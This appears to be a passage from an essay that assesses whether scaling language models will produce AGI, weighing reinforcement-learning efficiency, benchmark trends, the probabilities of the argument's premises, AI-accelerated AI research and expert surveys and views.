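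Ord is more pessimistic, for a reason to do with information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

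*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when *p* is 50 percent and only 0.08 bits when it is 1 percent. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 1 bit. In pretraining, a loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, so the same number of tokens yields about 28,000 bits. As tasks get longer, the model has to write more for each bit of reward.

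The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because most of the bits in ordinary text concern things like word choice, while the single bit from a reward concerns what the developer wants. One of Ord's readers pointed out that a constant disadvantage would increase the compute that reinforcement learning needs without making its returns diminish any faster. Ord accepted that inefficiency couldn't explain the whole pattern he had found.

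That pattern comes from published results for OpenAI's reasoning models, which improve with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning before they answer. Ord calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. An online version of the paper, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that a similar step would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Past increases in reinforcement learning were affordable only because developers started from a very low base. Ord therefore expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which users have to pay for every time.

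Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that is expensive today may soon be cheap. It also says the data on reinforcement learning are too thin for firm conclusions. Both points are fair, but falling prices don't help a developer who wants the next gain now, because the newest abilities need the longest reasoning.

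### Has progress slowed?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, shows no slowdown. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, so the most recent rate is about 16 points a year.

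Sceptics can accept these figures and still see diminishing returns. The score has risen in a straight line while spending has grown by more than half each year, so each point costs more than the last. AI systems now do much of the programming at the companies that build them, but the score has not yet begun to rise faster. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, which the current figures can't confirm or rule out. The scores also can't settle whether returns are diminishing, because the 15 points after 150 may not represent as much ability as the 15 before it, and developers train for many of the skills that benchmarks test.

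The index also doesn't separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. Chinchilla, a clear example of a better method, used about as much compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. It scored 67.5 percent on a broad test of knowledge, over 7 points more than Gopher. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction had halved about every eight months. At that rate, four years of research improve prediction as much as a 64-fold increase in compute would.

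The speed-up that Epoch found also roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024. Patel's sceptic had used scaling curves to estimate that a model would need about 10³⁵ operations of training to write a scientific paper reliably. Colossus 2 would take nearly 7 million years to do this at the rate assumed above. Yet by October 2026, an OpenAI model had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that software had checked. The sceptic's extrapolation from the loss failed to predict this because it left out the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

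This history favours the broad reading of the scaling claim over the strict one. But finding better methods also takes compute. Researchers usually have to test them at scale, because a method that looks best in a small experiment may not stay ahead in a large one. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to work out their training recipe.

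## How the premises combine, and what researchers believe

If general intelligence requires every premise of the scaling argument to be true, the simplest way to estimate the argument's chance of success is to give each premise a probability and multiply them. Five premises at 0.8 each give 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so someone can think each premise is likely and still expect the argument to fail.

Ruthenis's answers from 2023 give a much lower figure. Expressed as the chance that each premise is true, they are about 1, under 0.02 for text, about 0 for context, about 1, and 0.3 for training. The product is practically zero because the figures for text and context are so low. If he had fully accepted those two premises, it would be 0.3. His claim about training, which he called his weakest, makes almost no difference to the total, because even if he had been certain that training would succeed,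 the product would be under 0.02 before counting the context premise.

### Premises that stand or fall together

Plain multiplication is correct only if the premises are independent. Otherwise, each probability has to take the earlier premises as given:

*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B)

The premises of the scaling argument are related. If people's thoughts take only a few words to write down, a context window of a given size can hold more of them. Training also gets easier, because the written steps give the model something to learn from. Someone who accepts the premise about text should therefore consider the premises about context and training more likely.

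The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that human thinking mostly follows patterns a network can pick up from text. Suppose also that each of the five premises has a probability of 0.95 if it does and 0.35 if it doesn't. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.8, as before, but the chance that all five hold is 0.58 instead of 0.33.

However strongly the premises are correlated, the whole argument can't be more probable than its least probable premise. Ruthenis puts the probability of the premise about context near zero, so his total must also be near zero.

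### Premises with substitutes

The argument can still hold if one of its premises is false, provided that another method supplies the same capability. Latent reasoning could replace written reasoning, and external memory, such as files and search, could replace a very long context window.

Suppose each of these two premises has a fallback that works half the time when the premise fails. The chance of getting past each one rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the chance of getting past all five rises from 0.33 to 0.8³ × 0.9² = 0.41. With the same fallbacks, Ruthenis's product rises from practically zero to about 0.08. His estimate for training then matters a great deal, since certainty that training works would raise the product to about 0.26. He would probably not give external memory a 50 percent chance of working, because he thinks a model needs new instincts more than stored facts.

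Fallbacks can also make other premises less likely. For example, latent reasoning is harder to train than written reasoning. If relying on it cut the chance of successful training from 0.8 to 0.4, the total would fall from 0.41 to 0.39. The 0.41 applies only to the broad reading of the scaling claim, because the strict reading rules out most substitutes.

The result also depends on how someone divides the argument into premises. Splitting one premise into three usually makes the conclusion look less likely, although nothing about the world has changed, but a short list may leave out the premise that fails. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) wrote that he expected something fundamental to stop language models from improving exponentially, but had no idea what. A 30 percent chance of such an obstacle would lower the 0.33 to 0.23.

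Carlini was nevertheless wary of specific claims about what models could never do. He had once thought that next-token prediction couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He also listed supposed limits that models had at least partly overcome, such as being unable to do better than their training data. Language models trained on weak players' chess games can play better than any of those players did. He advised sceptics to name in advance an achievement that would change their minds.

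### Good enough to find what is missing

Language models could also lead to AGI without being sufficient themselves, if they became good enough at AI research to discover the missing part. If *s* is the chance that language models suffice and *r* is the chance that they find what is missing when they don't, the chance of reaching AGI by one of these routes is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*

With *s* at 0.33 and *r* at 0.3, this is 0.53. But *s* and *r* are related, because a weakness that keeps a model from being generally intelligent may also keep it from doing original research.

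A commenter in an online discussion about AGI made an argument of this kind. He could think of no reason to be confident that a training run of 10²⁹ operations would fail to produce a "barely sufficient" system. Such a system might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes but still able to develop a better design within another year or two. For example, it could learn a subject through slow, computation-heavy search, write large sets of problems with solutions, and train a new model on them. A better algorithm would learn the same things with far less computation, but the clumsy method might still be feasible.

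At the rate assumed earlier, Colossus 2 would need nearly seven years for a run of that size, so the run would be "affordable" only with much larger data centres. The commenter thought it quite possible that language models would fall short, but he objected to the idea that anyone could know this before the experiment. The author he was debating expected language models to stall before they transformed the world, but admitted he was much less confident of this than LeCun or Chollet.

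The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a discovery as important as the transformer, and asks how long it might take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if *T* years have passed since the last such discovery, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is

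*T* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of a comparable discovery within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same calculation gives an even chance of a discovery that important within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five. He thinks LeCun would keep deep learning but replace language models, whereas Marcus would combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

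Alexander anticipates the objection that a new design would take years to develop, as the transformer did before ChatGPT. He replies that most of those years went into building up computing power, which companies now have. He also expects discoveries to come faster than the rule predicts, because there are more researchers and AI can increasingly help them.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as proof that AGI is far away. Its numbers are less reliable, because Lindy's law is a way to guess when we know almost nothing except how long something has lasted. The law also estimates the wait for a discovery of a certain size, and the next such discovery might not be the one AGI needs.

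### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence that models can contribute to this kind of research. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated or led on more than 90 percent of the work, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

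Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from other organisations access comparable to its own staff's. But even an accurate index would measure AI's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes.

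That difference matters because people still do some of the steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

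If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

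(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

They measure ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore raise research productivity by 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

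Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that the actual figure has been around 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, an initial improvement of 1 percent leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6 percent. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress can continue below the threshold, but its growth rate falls unless companies keep adding people and chips.

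The conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. Much of the evidence on productivity also comes from workers' own reports, which were 1.4 to 2 times in one survey and about 4 times at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's effect on research has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

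A greater difficulty for this route is that AI may speed up the wrong part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are cheap to verify, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test. If AGI needs a new design, even very fast progress on efficiency might not produce one. Some improvements are also limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down. It could also accelerate mainly in mathematics, programming and other work that software can check, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

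### What surveys have asked

The best-known survey figure comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 percent of the 475 respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 67 percent of respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies.

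The question covered all current approaches, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models specifically. The phrase "scaling up" also suggests something close to the strict reading, so a respondent could have answered "unlikely" while expecting language models with better memory and a new training method to succeed. The answers don't show which premise the respondents doubted, and they predate most of the progress in reasoning models.

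In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead whether and when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. The survey used a version of the demanding occupational definition, requiring AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals. These dates provide little evidence about scaling, because someone who expects slow but steady scaling could give the same answer as someone who expects a new paradigm in the 2040s.

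Forecasters have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. These results are a good reason to distrust pessimistic forecasts for the next year or two, but they are weaker evidence about 2050, because models could keep improving on benchmarks and still lack a few important abilities.

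A panel of 12 experts working with Stanford University took a less optimistic view of scaling in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks there is too little new, high-quality data for scaling and that the computing power for leading models is too expensive. It expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel therefore doubts the premise about data and compute but leaves the broad reading open. Norvig, a member of the panel, had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

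### Which premise each person disputes

LeCun denies that a system can learn enough about the world by predicting text. Shortly before he left Meta in 2025, he said that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI, and in September 2026 the French publication Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path". Transformer reports that his new company, AMI Labs, is working on systems that predict the consequences of their own actions. He thus disputes the premises about text and training.

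Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose 2012 work on image recognition helped start the era of scaling, has a narrower objection. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in an "age of research", though with much bigger computers. He doubts that more data and compute will be enough without new ideas. He therefore rejects the strict reading, but a new idea could still turn out to be a modest change to a language model.

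Marcus thinks the weakest premise is that ability carries over to new problems. In an October 2025 talk, which he posted online in March 2026, he said that models often fail outside the kinds of material they trained on, a problem he had written about in 1998. He also compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on a chip, which eventually ended. R&D World reports that he pointed to the disappointing releases of Llama 4 and GPT-5 as signs that the gains from scaling were fading. Astra's results make those examples less persuasive, although in September 2026 Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

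Brockman, OpenAI's president, relies on the premise that Marcus rejects. In 2026, he said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and expected it within a couple of years. By AGI he meant a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though with uneven ability. He expects a single kind of model to handle speech, images and text. He also argues that better pretraining makes later training easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when trying out ideas. His forecast therefore depends on training as well as transfer, but hardly at all on manual skills.

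Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts more weight on AI research done by AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He was worried enough about the pace to call for regulation and a broader slowdown. His view is compatible with Sutskever's, since models that can do research would be most valuable if the field lacks new ideas.
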